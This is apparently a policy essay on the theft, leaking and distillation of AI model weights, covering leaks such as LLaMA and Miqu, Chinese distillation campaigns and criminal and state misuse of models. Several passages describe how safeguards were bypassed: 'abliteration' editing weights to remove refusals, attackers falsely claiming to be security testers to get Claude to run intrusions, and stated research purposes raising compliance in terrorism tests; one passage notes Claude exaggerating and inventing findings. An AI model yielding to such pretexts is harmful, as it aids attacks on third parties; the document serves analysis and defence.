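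Other uses need very little computing power. Nevo put the cost of running a large language model in 2024 at under half a cent per 1,000 tokens (fragments of text). At that price, ten million tokens, enough for many thousands of long answers, would cost less than $50. A terrorist who wants one set of instructions needs to run only one copy of the model for a few hours. The need for chips is therefore a strong barrier to a thief who wants to compete with the owner, but it does almost nothing to stop one who wants to cause a single disaster.

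Defending against the owner may take relatively little computing power. According to Gupta, American officials disclosed in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software able to break some encryption standards, though Daily Sabah describes the discoveries only as unspecified. A government that stole such a model would not have to break as many codes as the owner. It could run a modest number of copies to find which of its own codes were unsafe, then change them. This may give a threatened state a good deal of protection without coming close to the owner's capacity, but messages that another agency had already collected would remain readable.

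Export controls affect who can use stolen weights. The strong chip controls that Dario Amodei wants would make a stolen American model less useful to China's army and security services. They would also make China less able to resist if an American government used the same model to dominate it. Both effects depend on how many copies China can run, so the controls cannot produce one without the other.

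### Which kinds of power each thief could check

Theft does little to weaken a commercial monopoly, because the states most able to steal the weights don't want to sell access to them. A public leak would help customers more, but it would most likely require an insider or a careless partner.

Under present conditions, stolen weights are least useful as a check on power when a group takes over its own country's government. The thief most likely to succeed is a foreign government, which can use its copy to protect itself but has no simple way to help another country's citizens. It could pass the weights to the opposition there, but that would reveal the theft.

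Theft can matter as a check on one state's dominance over others, mainly between the two largest AI powers. China has the hackers to steal an American model and many of the chips needed to run it at scale. The United States could likewise steal and use a Chinese one. Theft gives weaker protection to a state with good hackers but few chips. Russia's intelligence service showed in the SolarWinds operation that it can break into well-guarded organisations, but Banerjee doubts that Russia has the chips to compete commercially, and the same shortage would limit its military use of a stolen model. It could still use the model to look for holes in its own defences.

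| Who gets the weights | Likely to succeed now? | Could check a monopoly | Could check capture at home | Could check dominance by another state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with skilled hackers and many chips | Yes, if it makes theft a priority | Hardly | Hardly | Substantially, for as long as the copy is current |
| State with skilled hackers and few chips | Yes, if it makes theft a priority | No | Hardly | Only by improving its own defences |
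| Criminal gang | Seldom | No | No | No |
| Insider who publishes the weights | Seldom | Partly | Only if opponents have servers | Partly, and most for states with many chips |

A government with few chips gives up much less by publishing stolen weights than one with plenty, which has good reason to keep them to itself. If it wanted to damage the American companies or burden their government with new threats, it might post the weights anonymously. Banerjee expects states to avoid publicizing their own crime, and that is probably right in most cases. But the states least able to use a stolen model as a check also have the least to lose from leaking it.

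### How long states will be able to steal

Even the check that states provide may be temporary. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the scaling policy that Anthropic rewrote in February 2026 recommends that the whole industry protect models against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4. At that security level, leading agencies could expect to steal weights only through their top-priority operations.

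Thiergart and colleagues intend SL5 to go further and withstand institutions whose expertise is years ahead of anything publicly known. Ladish said in 2024 that RAND thought the necessary research might take as long as five years, and he guessed that strong enough protection would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Few companies would pay that alone. Rosen said that cutting systems off from outside networks and limiting staff access would also slow the development of new models. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

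If governments do require it, the strongest security may arrive at about the same time as the models people most fear could be used to seize power. Anthropic followed this pattern on a small scale when it decided to improve its defences before training a new base model. A company or state that reached SL5 before building such a dangerous model would have little to fear from foreign spies. Leaks would then have limited the owners of today's weaker models but not the owner of a far more dangerous one.

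## What past leaks and copying did to the leaders' advantage

Outsiders can study only two confirmed leaks of an AI company's weights, one from Meta in 2023 and one from Mistral in 2024. Neither was the best model at the time. Since then, rivals have copied far more by distillation, which means training on a model's outputs without obtaining its weights. A leak matters less if the public would soon have had an equally good model anyway.

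### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. The company published the code that runs them but gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. According to CyberScoop, Meta described the release as "further democratizing access" to AI research.

A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which downloaders pass pieces of the file to each other, so there is no central site to shut down. VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Later in March, at Meta's request, the code-sharing site GitHub removed a script for downloading the model,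 but by then people had saved and shared their own copies.

Programmers began adapting LLaMA within days. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that stored the weights at low precision so that the smallest model could run on a laptop. Three days later Stanford researchers announced Alpaca. They had trained the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers that an OpenAI model had written, for less than $600 in total. At the end of the month university researchers announced Vicuna, which they had trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online.

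Academic researchers were careful with Meta's weights. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The group behind Vicuna published only the difference between its weights and Meta's, so users also needed LLaMA's weights to run the model. *Runaway LLaMA* noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked weights freely while conscientious researchers obeyed the rules.

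On 6 June, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They feared that people would use the model for spam, fraud, malware and harassment, and asked how Meta had assessed the risk before releasing it (letter published by Hawley's office, 2023). They thought Meta had done little to vet applicants. The model was now available to anyone in the world "without monitoring or oversight", they wrote (*Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but Meta restated its commitment to open science. Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Businesses could use it too, although the very largest needed a separate licence.

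### What the leak changed

Much of this would have happened without the leak. Stanford's researchers were the kind of applicants Meta wanted to reach, so they could probably have built Alpaca anyway. Other developers had already published large language models, including BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022. In early May 2023 MosaicML released a model with 7 billion weights that matched the LLaMA of the same size in the company's own tests. The leak gave the public a model of that quality about two months sooner. Meta released Llama 2 four and a half months after the leak.

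These dates may understate the effect, because the leak could have encouraged some of the later releases. In an interview with the investor Elad Gil, Mistral's chief executive Arthur Mensch said that his company had seen a community building on the smallest LLaMA, thought the model wasn't good enough, and set out to make a better one of the same size (Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*). Many members of that community could not have obtained the weights through Meta's application process. But Mistral also had an advantage unrelated to the leak, since two of its three founders had helped build LLaMA at Meta and brought that knowledge with them.

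It is unclear whether the leak led Meta to publish Llama 2. A company that has already lost control of one model gives up less by releasing the next, but Meta already favoured sharing its research before the leak. Zuckerberg later argued for open release on the grounds that models were likely to be stolen, which suggests that the leak may have influenced him but doesn't show that Meta would otherwise have kept Llama 2 closed.

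The LLaMA leak did not weaken OpenAI, which was in the lead. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, eleven days after the link to LLaMA appeared. Hobbyists valued having a model they could modify and run at home, but OpenAI's advantage came from GPT-4, whose weights had not leaked.

### Miqu and Numbat

In January 2024 a user named "Miqu Dev" posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and on the same day an anonymous user linked to it on 4chan. According to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in early tests by enthusiasts, and on one test it beat every model except GPT-4. People disagreed about its origin, and some suspected Mistral of leaking it deliberately, since the company often released models without fanfare, VentureBeat reported.

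Mensch confirmed the leak on 31 January in a post that Dataconomy (2024) reproduced. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked an old model, which Mistral had built by retraining Llama 2 so that it could start working with a few customers quickly. The leaked copy was a low-precision version. It carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner identify a file, but this did not prevent the leak. Mistral had given customers their own copies, so the model's security depended on those customers' employees.

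The Miqu leak gave the public a better model than Mistral had chosen to publish, but it seems to have done the company little damage. Less than a month later, Mistral announced a stronger model, Mistral Large, and Microsoft began selling access to it.

A third case shows how hard a leak can be to confirm. In *numbat*, an anonymous Hugging Face user, burner22, claimed in November 2026 to have posted part of an unfinished Anthropic model. The page listed 772 files of weights, about 7.7 terabytes in all, but offered only the first. Nobody could run the model from one file and compare its answers with Claude's, so outsiders could not tell at once whether it was real. A genuine leak would have meant that someone had copied the work of a leading closed developer, but even a hoax could have alarmed the company's customers or persuaded a rival government that the weights were circulating.

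### Copying through the front door

Distillation has affected the leading companies much more directly. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects American civilian networks, issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The advisory said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had sent millions of requests since at least late 2024 to models including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

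American companies try to refuse customers in China, so the accused companies needed intermediaries. According to the agencies, they used a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hid where requests came from. They spread the work over pools of paid accounts, and a central system sent each request to an account that had not yet reached its limit. Such accounts can be recognisable because they are active around the clock, unlike a human customer's, and a new subscription may reach its maximum use almost at once.

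The agencies said DeepSeek had used American models to improve reasoning, writing and legal work in its V3 and R1 models. They said Moonshot had used them to improve mathematics and software engineering in its Kimi models since at least mid-2025, and that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop its models' step-by-step reasoning.

The accusation had been made before. In April Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had described campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. In February Anthropic had reported that three companies held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.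 DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the total, although it may have drawn more from other companies' models.

DeepSeek had already denied part of the charge. In a 2025 *Nature* paper about R1, it said it had not deliberately trained the underlying model on answers from OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data contained many such answers, which the model might have learned from indirectly. This explanation is hard to disprove from the finished model, for the same reason that Denain and Wu gave little weight to GLM-5 calling itself Claude.

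### How much of the progress came from copying

The companies that run the American models can count requests, so they have fairly good evidence of large-scale copying. They know much less about what the copying achieved. The NSA, FBI and CISA claim that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, as CyberScoop reported, and that it has narrowed the performance gap and cut the cost of research and computing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. To measure the effect, someone would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the two. Only the accused companies could do that with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the results.

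The amount of copied text is a poor measure of how much the copying helped. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion copied tokens would be less than 0.1% of the total. But developers use most of their training text to teach a model language and general knowledge. They teach it to reason, write code and follow instructions with much smaller amounts of carefully chosen material, and answers from a stronger model are well suited to this. Alpaca's 52,000 examples were enough to turn a model that only continued text into a usable assistant.

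The cost figures are open to dispute too. When R1 appeared in January 2025, many Americans took its reported training cost of about $6 million as a sign that China had found a far cheaper way to build AI. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that a year later the picture looked more complicated and in some ways more troubling. The agencies object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure leaves out the true cost of data it obtained by distillation. The objection is fair, but DeepSeek had explained that the figure covered only V3's final training run and excluded earlier research, so it would have been misleading as a total even without any copying.

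Other evidence suggests that the Chinese companies did a good deal of their own work. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research computing on something other than the final training runs, although that could include experiments with copied answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies acknowledged that distillation is also an ordinary technique that companies use on their own models. A company that obtained good answers illicitly would still need the skill and chips to train on them.

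Copying did not make the followers equal to the leaders either. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* found that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST is part of the US government, which wants buyers to choose American models, but the finding is consistent with distillation. A student model cannot learn from answers its teacher has not yet given, so a company that relied on distillation alone would always be behind.

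The agencies suggest that American companies counter copying by secretly sending suspected copiers to a weaker model, varying the style of answers, and altering responses to confirmed copiers. These measures resemble the Anthropic policy that Konwinski objected to. Honest researchers can look like copiers, and they would have no way of knowing that the company had given them worse answers. Defending a lead in this way gives the leading companies more power over their customers.

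If these measures work, they will also be the best available test of the agencies' claim. If the gap between American and Chinese models widens soon afterwards, copying was probably a major reason the gap had been small. If the gap stays the same, the Chinese companies either need the copied answers less than the agencies think or have found other ways to get them.

### How many months a leak is worth

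Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put two leading open models four to seven months behind on cybersecurity tasks. Scott Alexander estimated six months. Developers of open models can tune them to well-known public tests, so the lag measured on those tests may be slightly too short.

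By these estimates, if the best model on sale leaks on the day of its release, the public gets it about four months before an equally capable open model arrives. If it leaks after three months, the public gains about one month. After four months, a leak makes hardly any difference to what people can do, although it may still embarrass the owner.

Leaks seldom happen on the first day, so the average gain is smaller. Take again the illustrative 5% chance of a leak in any month, which is probably too high for public leaks. If an equal open model appears after *L* months, the owner keeps the model to itself for an average of

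(1 − 0.95^*L*) ÷ 0.0513

months before one or the other ends its exclusive access. Subtracting this from *L* gives the average number of months by which a leak brings public access forward.

| Months until an equal open model appears | Gain from a leak on the first day | Average gain at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Epoch's estimate) | 4 months | about 12 days |
| 7 (the institute's upper figure) | 7 months | about 1 month |
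| 10 | 10 months | about 2 months |
| 18 | 18 months | about 6 months |

A lag of 18 months is four and a half times as long as a lag of four months, but the average gain is about sixteen times as large, because a longer lag gives a leak more time to happen and makes it more valuable when it does.

A short lag therefore makes leaks matter less, both as a check on concentrated power and as a danger. Someone who needs a year of exclusive access to a model on sale will lose it after about four months even if the weights never leak, though a plan that needs only three months might still succeed. A criminal who gets a leaked model could have downloaded something similar a few months later. The leak still takes away a few months in which software companies could have fixed weaknesses or health agencies could have prepared.

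The danger may shrink less than the benefit, however. If careful open developers remove some dangerous abilities before publishing their models, the lag for those abilities could be much longer than four months.

The lag matters less to a state that steals weights to run on chips it already owns, because it may want a lead over its rivals rather than access for its citizens. But stealing a model that is already on sale still puts the state only about four months ahead of the models it could have downloaded.

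### When the lag is longer than it looks

All these estimates compare open models with closed models that anyone can pay to use. A company that keeps its best model to itself may be further ahead than the estimates indicate, because competitors can't distil a model they can't query and may not know which abilities to aim for.

Suppose a company finishes a model and uses it in-house for six months before selling it, and open developers need another four months to match it. A leak on the day the model was finished would give the public its capabilities ten months sooner. If the company never sells the model and nobody else matches it for eighteen months, the gain is the full eighteen months, as in the bottom row of the table. Some models are kept unreleased. Anthropic, for example, has no plan to release its Model 2. Nobody outside these companies can say how long open developers would take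 to match such a model.

A leak matters most for the models that would most help someone take power in secret. Market competition will end exclusive access to a product within months, but it may do nothing about a model that its owner uses only internally. Rivals cannot distill such a model either. Theft might be their only way to obtain it, and it would also give the thief the most capable system in the world.

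The advantage from a stolen model also lasts longer than four months if the thief uses the copy to do research. Suppose the copy doubles the speed of the thief's research, and an equal open model appears four months later. By then the thief has done work that would have taken eight months at its old pace, while a developer that waited for the open model has done four months' worth. Both now work at double speed, so the other developer needs two more months to make up the difference. If the copy had stayed exclusive for eighteen months, the other developer would need nine.

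The thief's supply of chips would still limit its research, as Stein-Perlman's argument implies. The owner would have the same model and probably more chips, so it would pull further ahead of the thief even as the thief pulled ahead of everyone else. The lead could also grow if each new model made research faster, and a head start of a few months could then matter more than we would expect from today's measured lag.

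### What East Germany gained by stealing

The best evidence on how much stolen technology helps a follower comes from the Cold War. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, ran a large network of informants in West German companies, and records of what they sent back survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used those records in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much East Germany gained from the spying.

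The economists matched 151,627 pieces of information from 1970 to 1989 to sixteen industries, using keywords the Stasi had attached to each item. They then tested whether industries that received more information in one three-year period narrowed their productivity gap with West Germany in the next. Productivity means the output an industry gets from a given amount of labour and equipment. Spies might have collected more in industries where West Germany was inventing more, so the economists repeated the test using only informants who were already active in 1970, and again using the departure of informants who stopped reporting. Both checks supported the main result. The economists also found no comparable effect on the gap between West Germany and other Western countries, which did not receive the stolen information.

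The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) concludes that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War, a difference worth roughly 10 billion euros a year. That was a large gain from the work of a few hundred handlers and their informants, but East Germany remained far behind.

In electronics, the industry the Stasi targeted most, twenty years of theft slowed East Germany's decline relative to West Germany but did not reverse it. In an earlier version of the study, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) estimated that West German electronics was 4.8 times as productive as East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. They estimated that without the spying, the 1989 figure would have been about 6.6.

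Most of East Germany's benefit from spying on West Germany came from a few very good items, and industries already close to West German standards gained most. In the industries furthest behind, the effect was too weak to distinguish from zero. The economists suggest that engineers need enough skill before they can use what someone else has discovered. According to The Diplomat (2017), the Soviet Union often lacked that skill, and its stolen designs frequently led to technical dead ends. East Germany was an easier case because it had unusual access to a neighbour with a similar economy.

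The spying also displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information went on to apply for fewer patents, a rough measure of research, though the gain from theft was larger than this loss. In remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for becoming a world leader. The historian Kristie Macrakis, quoted in the same piece, thought the programme stalled in the late 1970s and 1980s, when East Germany tried to make advanced memory chips.

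A thief can run stolen weights without the skill needed to use the Stasi's documents, but needs that skill to build the next version. Chinese companies are a few months behind the leaders and have many capable researchers, so they resemble the East German industries that gained most from those documents. A country with few AI researchers could use the stolen model but would get little help in building another.

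The comparison also suggests that a single leak matters less than steady access. The Stasi received thousands of items a year for two decades, and even that only helped East Germany keep up. Distillation resembles the Stasi's network more than a single stolen file does, because the copier can query each new model as it comes out. The six companies' accounts with American providers may therefore have narrowed the gap more than the LLaMA or Miqu leak did.

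Theft has sometimes ended a monopoly for good. Glitz and Meyersson describe how two monks smuggled silkworm eggs from China into the Byzantine Empire in the sixth century, which broke China's monopoly on making silk and Persia's on trading it with the West. Silk then became one of the empire's most profitable goods. Like weights, the eggs could be copied, but silkworms did not become obsolete within months, so the theft gave the empire a lasting industry.

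The United States is a partial exception to Meyersson's rule. In the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, American spies went to Britain for new machines and for skilled workers who could run and maintain them. The country went on to lead the world in industry. It had gained people who could improve on what it had taken. Mistral had such people too, since two of LLaMA's developers founded it with a colleague from elsewhere.

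## What criminals and authoritarian states do with models beyond their makers' control

Nobody has publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model. The closest evidence of what thieves would do with one comes from open-weight models, whose makers also can't monitor how they are used. These models are weaker than the best closed ones, so their record probably understates what someone could do with a stolen model. It may also overstate how many people would benefit, because any criminal can download an open-weight model, while a spy agency would probably keep a stolen one to itself.

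In late 2026 Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before publishing it, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights. China's commerce ministry had just proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure. Someone who broke into one of these companies might find the version from before the cuts.

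A criminal's use of a model matters less if the criminal could have done the same thing without it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) uses the term *marginal risk* for how much a model raises a danger above what people can already do. A leak adds marginal risk only if the user could not have got the same help from a search engine, ordinary hacking tools or a model hosted by a company.

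### Models that no longer refuse

People can stop an open-weight model from refusing requests with a technique called *abliteration*. They compare the model's internal signals when it refuses with those when it answers, then edit the weights to suppress the difference. In July 2026, the newsletter Transformer counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to 何 (2026) in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* later reported more than 8,000 results for "abliterated" alone.

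The two counts used different search terms, so comparing them does not show growth. They also include many versions of the same few models and give little information about who uses them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Some uploaders are open about other uses. 何 reports that in October Hugging Face took down a version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking, but left up others by the same person.

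Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to keep terrorists from exploiting technology, has tested how much help such models give. Its pilot, described in *Guardrails Under Test*, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Two models that had lost their safeguards complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The others were far from reliable. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated purpose changed from causing harm to doing research, even though the technical content stayed the same.

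The testers also compared the answers with what a competent person could find by searching the web for a similar time. Fifteen models gave at least one answer on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond the search results. Only two models had lost their safeguards, so at least 13 did this with safeguards in place. Claude, a closed model, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, so whether a company had published the weights did not predict how an unaltered model would behave. Someone willing to lie about their purpose could often get help without using a stripped or stolen model.

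These results concern text, and a dangerous answer is not enough to build a weapon. Tech Against Terrorism also lists more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI provided operational help. The list covers AI tools in general, so it cannot show how often attackers used a stripped model. It also does not establish that any of the attacks would have failed without AI.

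### Hacking on someone else's servers

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers it linked to the Chinese government were using Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. They used the model on Anthropic's servers, without a copy of their own, and got around its refusals by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm, according to AP's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China* (2025). Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, and as many as four of the intrusions succeeded before Anthropic closed the accounts, according to Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks*.

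A Chinese intelligence service could have attacked the same targets without Claude, though perhaps fewer of them at once. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* notes that the hackers mostly used commercial or freely available tools against existing weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. Claude also exaggerated some findings and invented others. With stolen weights, the hackers would not have had to deceive the model, and Anthropic could not have cut them off.

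Criminals have also used hosted models. The security company Arete reports in *Threat Actors Leverage AI for EDR Evasion* that one attacker built a ransomware toolkit with help from Claude Opus and the programming assistant Cursor, using them to write and test code that could evade security software.

Safeguards on hosted models seem to turn some attackers away. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, followed one attacker who gave orders to a DeepSeek model over the messaging app Telegram. The model searched for targets, found tools to exploit their weaknesses and launched attacks without further help, although the damage that Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand. The news site Forkast says the attacker chose DeepSeek after Western companies' controls blocked the work, and used it through DeepSeek's own online service. If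 so, the attacker needed only a supplier with weaker controls and never had to download the weights.

### What Artex adds to the evidence

On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers linked to China were suspected of breaking into several American government systems, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. They used Artex, a program that automates hacking, according to The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*. China denied involvement. Republic World's *China-Linked Hackers Target FBI, CIA Networks Using AI-Powered Tool Artex* adds that a Chinese engineer released Artex that summer to help organisations test their defences, and that the extent of the breaches remains unclear.

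Artex has no AI model of its own, so users connect it to one, which could be Claude, GPT or Grok as well as DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. The FBI found that the attacker-controlled copies of Artex it examined mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, which were capable and cheap and showed few signs of safeguards when the user claimed to be testing security (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). Published accounts of the CIA and FBI breaches do not identify the model used.

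Even if the hackers used a DeepSeek model, that wouldn't show they had downloaded it, because DeepSeek both publishes its weights and sells access to models on its servers. Amazon found one Artex campaign that stole other people's passwords and keys for AI services, then used them to pay for the AI that searched for more. That campaign ran on hosted models. The agency breaches are evidence that AI helps hackers, but not yet evidence of what people do with downloaded weights.

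The same is true of most other known Artex attacks. A Chinese-speaking attacker used the program with Anthropic's Claude Code to attack three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. South Korean police arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with Artex. Reports differ widely on the scale of a campaign by the Chinese espionage group Vapor Panda. The Vanguard USA says the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days, while iAfrica says it attacked more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.

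CISA says in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that these programs let hackers work faster and against more targets, but have not changed hackers' methods or the weaknesses they attack. Anthropic found something similar on its own servers, where all 13,873 observations of malicious activity in one report fitted an existing catalogue of hackers' methods. But the catalogue has no category for an AI that runs the whole attack, and Anthropic considers such use the mark of its most dangerous users.

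There may already be an exception. Amazon said Chinese hackers had used Cairn, a similar program, to find what seemed to be a previously unknown software flaw (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Doing familiar things faster can still cause a great deal of harm. Firms that help hacking victims reported 30 to 100% more breaches over a month than a year earlier, though AI may not account for all of the rise.

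Criminals may gain more from AI than states do. A large intelligence service already has skilled hackers, so AI mostly lets it run more attacks. The FBI says Artex lets people with little technical skill run complicated attacks on many targets at once, which they probably could not do unaided. Criminals are getting this help from models that companies already publish or sell.

Artex also shows how hard it is to withdraw code once it is public. Its developer removed the public code on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading, and in early November researchers found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet.

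### What 153 novices could do in a laboratory

The best test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous biology took place in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, which attempted tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet, so the comparison directly measured marginal risk.

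The main result was that 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better in four of the five individual tasks. The largest of these gaps was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, just short of the usual standard for a reliable difference. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but plausible values ranged from 0.74 to 2.62.

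The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because only about nine people completed the sequence. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have missed the effect more often than not. The participants were also volunteers working for a limited time, whereas a committed group could spend years on the problem or recruit a trained biologist.

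Written tests had been more alarming. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model's practical knowledge of dangerous biology and its ability to solve laboratory problems. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Other open models scored about as well, and the best models came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. A leaked closed model would therefore have added little to what people could already download. The novices' results suggest that a good written answer is much easier to get than a successful experiment.

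Newer models may have narrowed that gap. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive tests, that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That does not mean the tests showed it would. But David Krueger, a machine learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons the same month that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models.

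Anthropic's warning concerns governments that have laboratories and trained staff but lack expertise. Such a government could gain more from a stolen model than a lone beginner, who would struggle in the laboratory, or a major power that employs many experts. It might be unable to steal a model on its own and have to rely on an ally, a seller or a public leak.

People have already misused a hosted model in ways relevant to biological weapons. CBS News reports that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Such users don't need leaked weights to start, but if they had a copy, they would never face a ban, and the authorities might never hear of the attempt.

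### What armies, police and censors use

In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers from Chinese institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing military intelligence. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised and that the version used was outdated, but it could not take the weights back.

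Researchers linked to the Chinese army have also trained small models on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's closed models. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents describing this in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. Sunny Cheung, a researcher at the Jamestown Foundation who analysed more than 60 of the papers, thinks the researchers were trying to capture the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is harder to teach than correct answers. They could then run the small models on their own modest hardware.

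These papers and patents are better evidence of interest in American models than of any military advantage from them. Researchers can publish papers on systems the army never uses, and the most useful work is probably secret. The army could also have built much of this on Chinese models, which have improved a great deal since ChatBIT, leaving less reason to adapt an American open-weight model. But the continued copying from closed American models suggests that the researchers thought they could still learn from those models.

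A stolen frontier model would give the army the reasoning ability it is trying to imitate, and the model's owner could not block the army's requests or give it worse answers. The army could run the model on a secret network and train it on classified material. But the model would need far more hardware than the small distilled models, which the researchers chose partly because they could run anywhere. The theft would therefore mostly help with work that a few central servers could do.

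Police and censors have less need for a stolen model. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned ChatGPT accounts whose users were debugging a tool to monitor Western social media for protests against China. The users claimed that the tool sent reports to the Chinese authorities. It appeared to run on a version of Llama, so its developers were apparently using a hosted model for programming and an open one for surveillance. A month later TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples for teaching a language model to recognise politically sensitive writing, from complaints about rural poverty to satire.

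Chinese censors have long used lists of forbidden words and large numbers of human reviewers. Language models help governments silence criticism because they can catch insults that use none of the forbidden words and read far more messages than people can. A stolen frontier model might make better judgements, but a small, cheap model would be more practical for most of the work because there is so much text.

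Protecting American weights would therefore do little to reduce ordinary censorship in China. That could change if AI could replace the officials, but no public evidence shows how close the Chinese government is to doing this.

### Defenders who could not use closed models

The clearest benefit from freely available weights so far came when Hugging Face used an open model to investigate the July 2026 break-in after closed models refused to help. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder, told a conference in Helsinki that the company had tried several models before turning to an open one, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. The team could train the open model further for the task and run it on its own machines, so no outside company's rules could stop the work.

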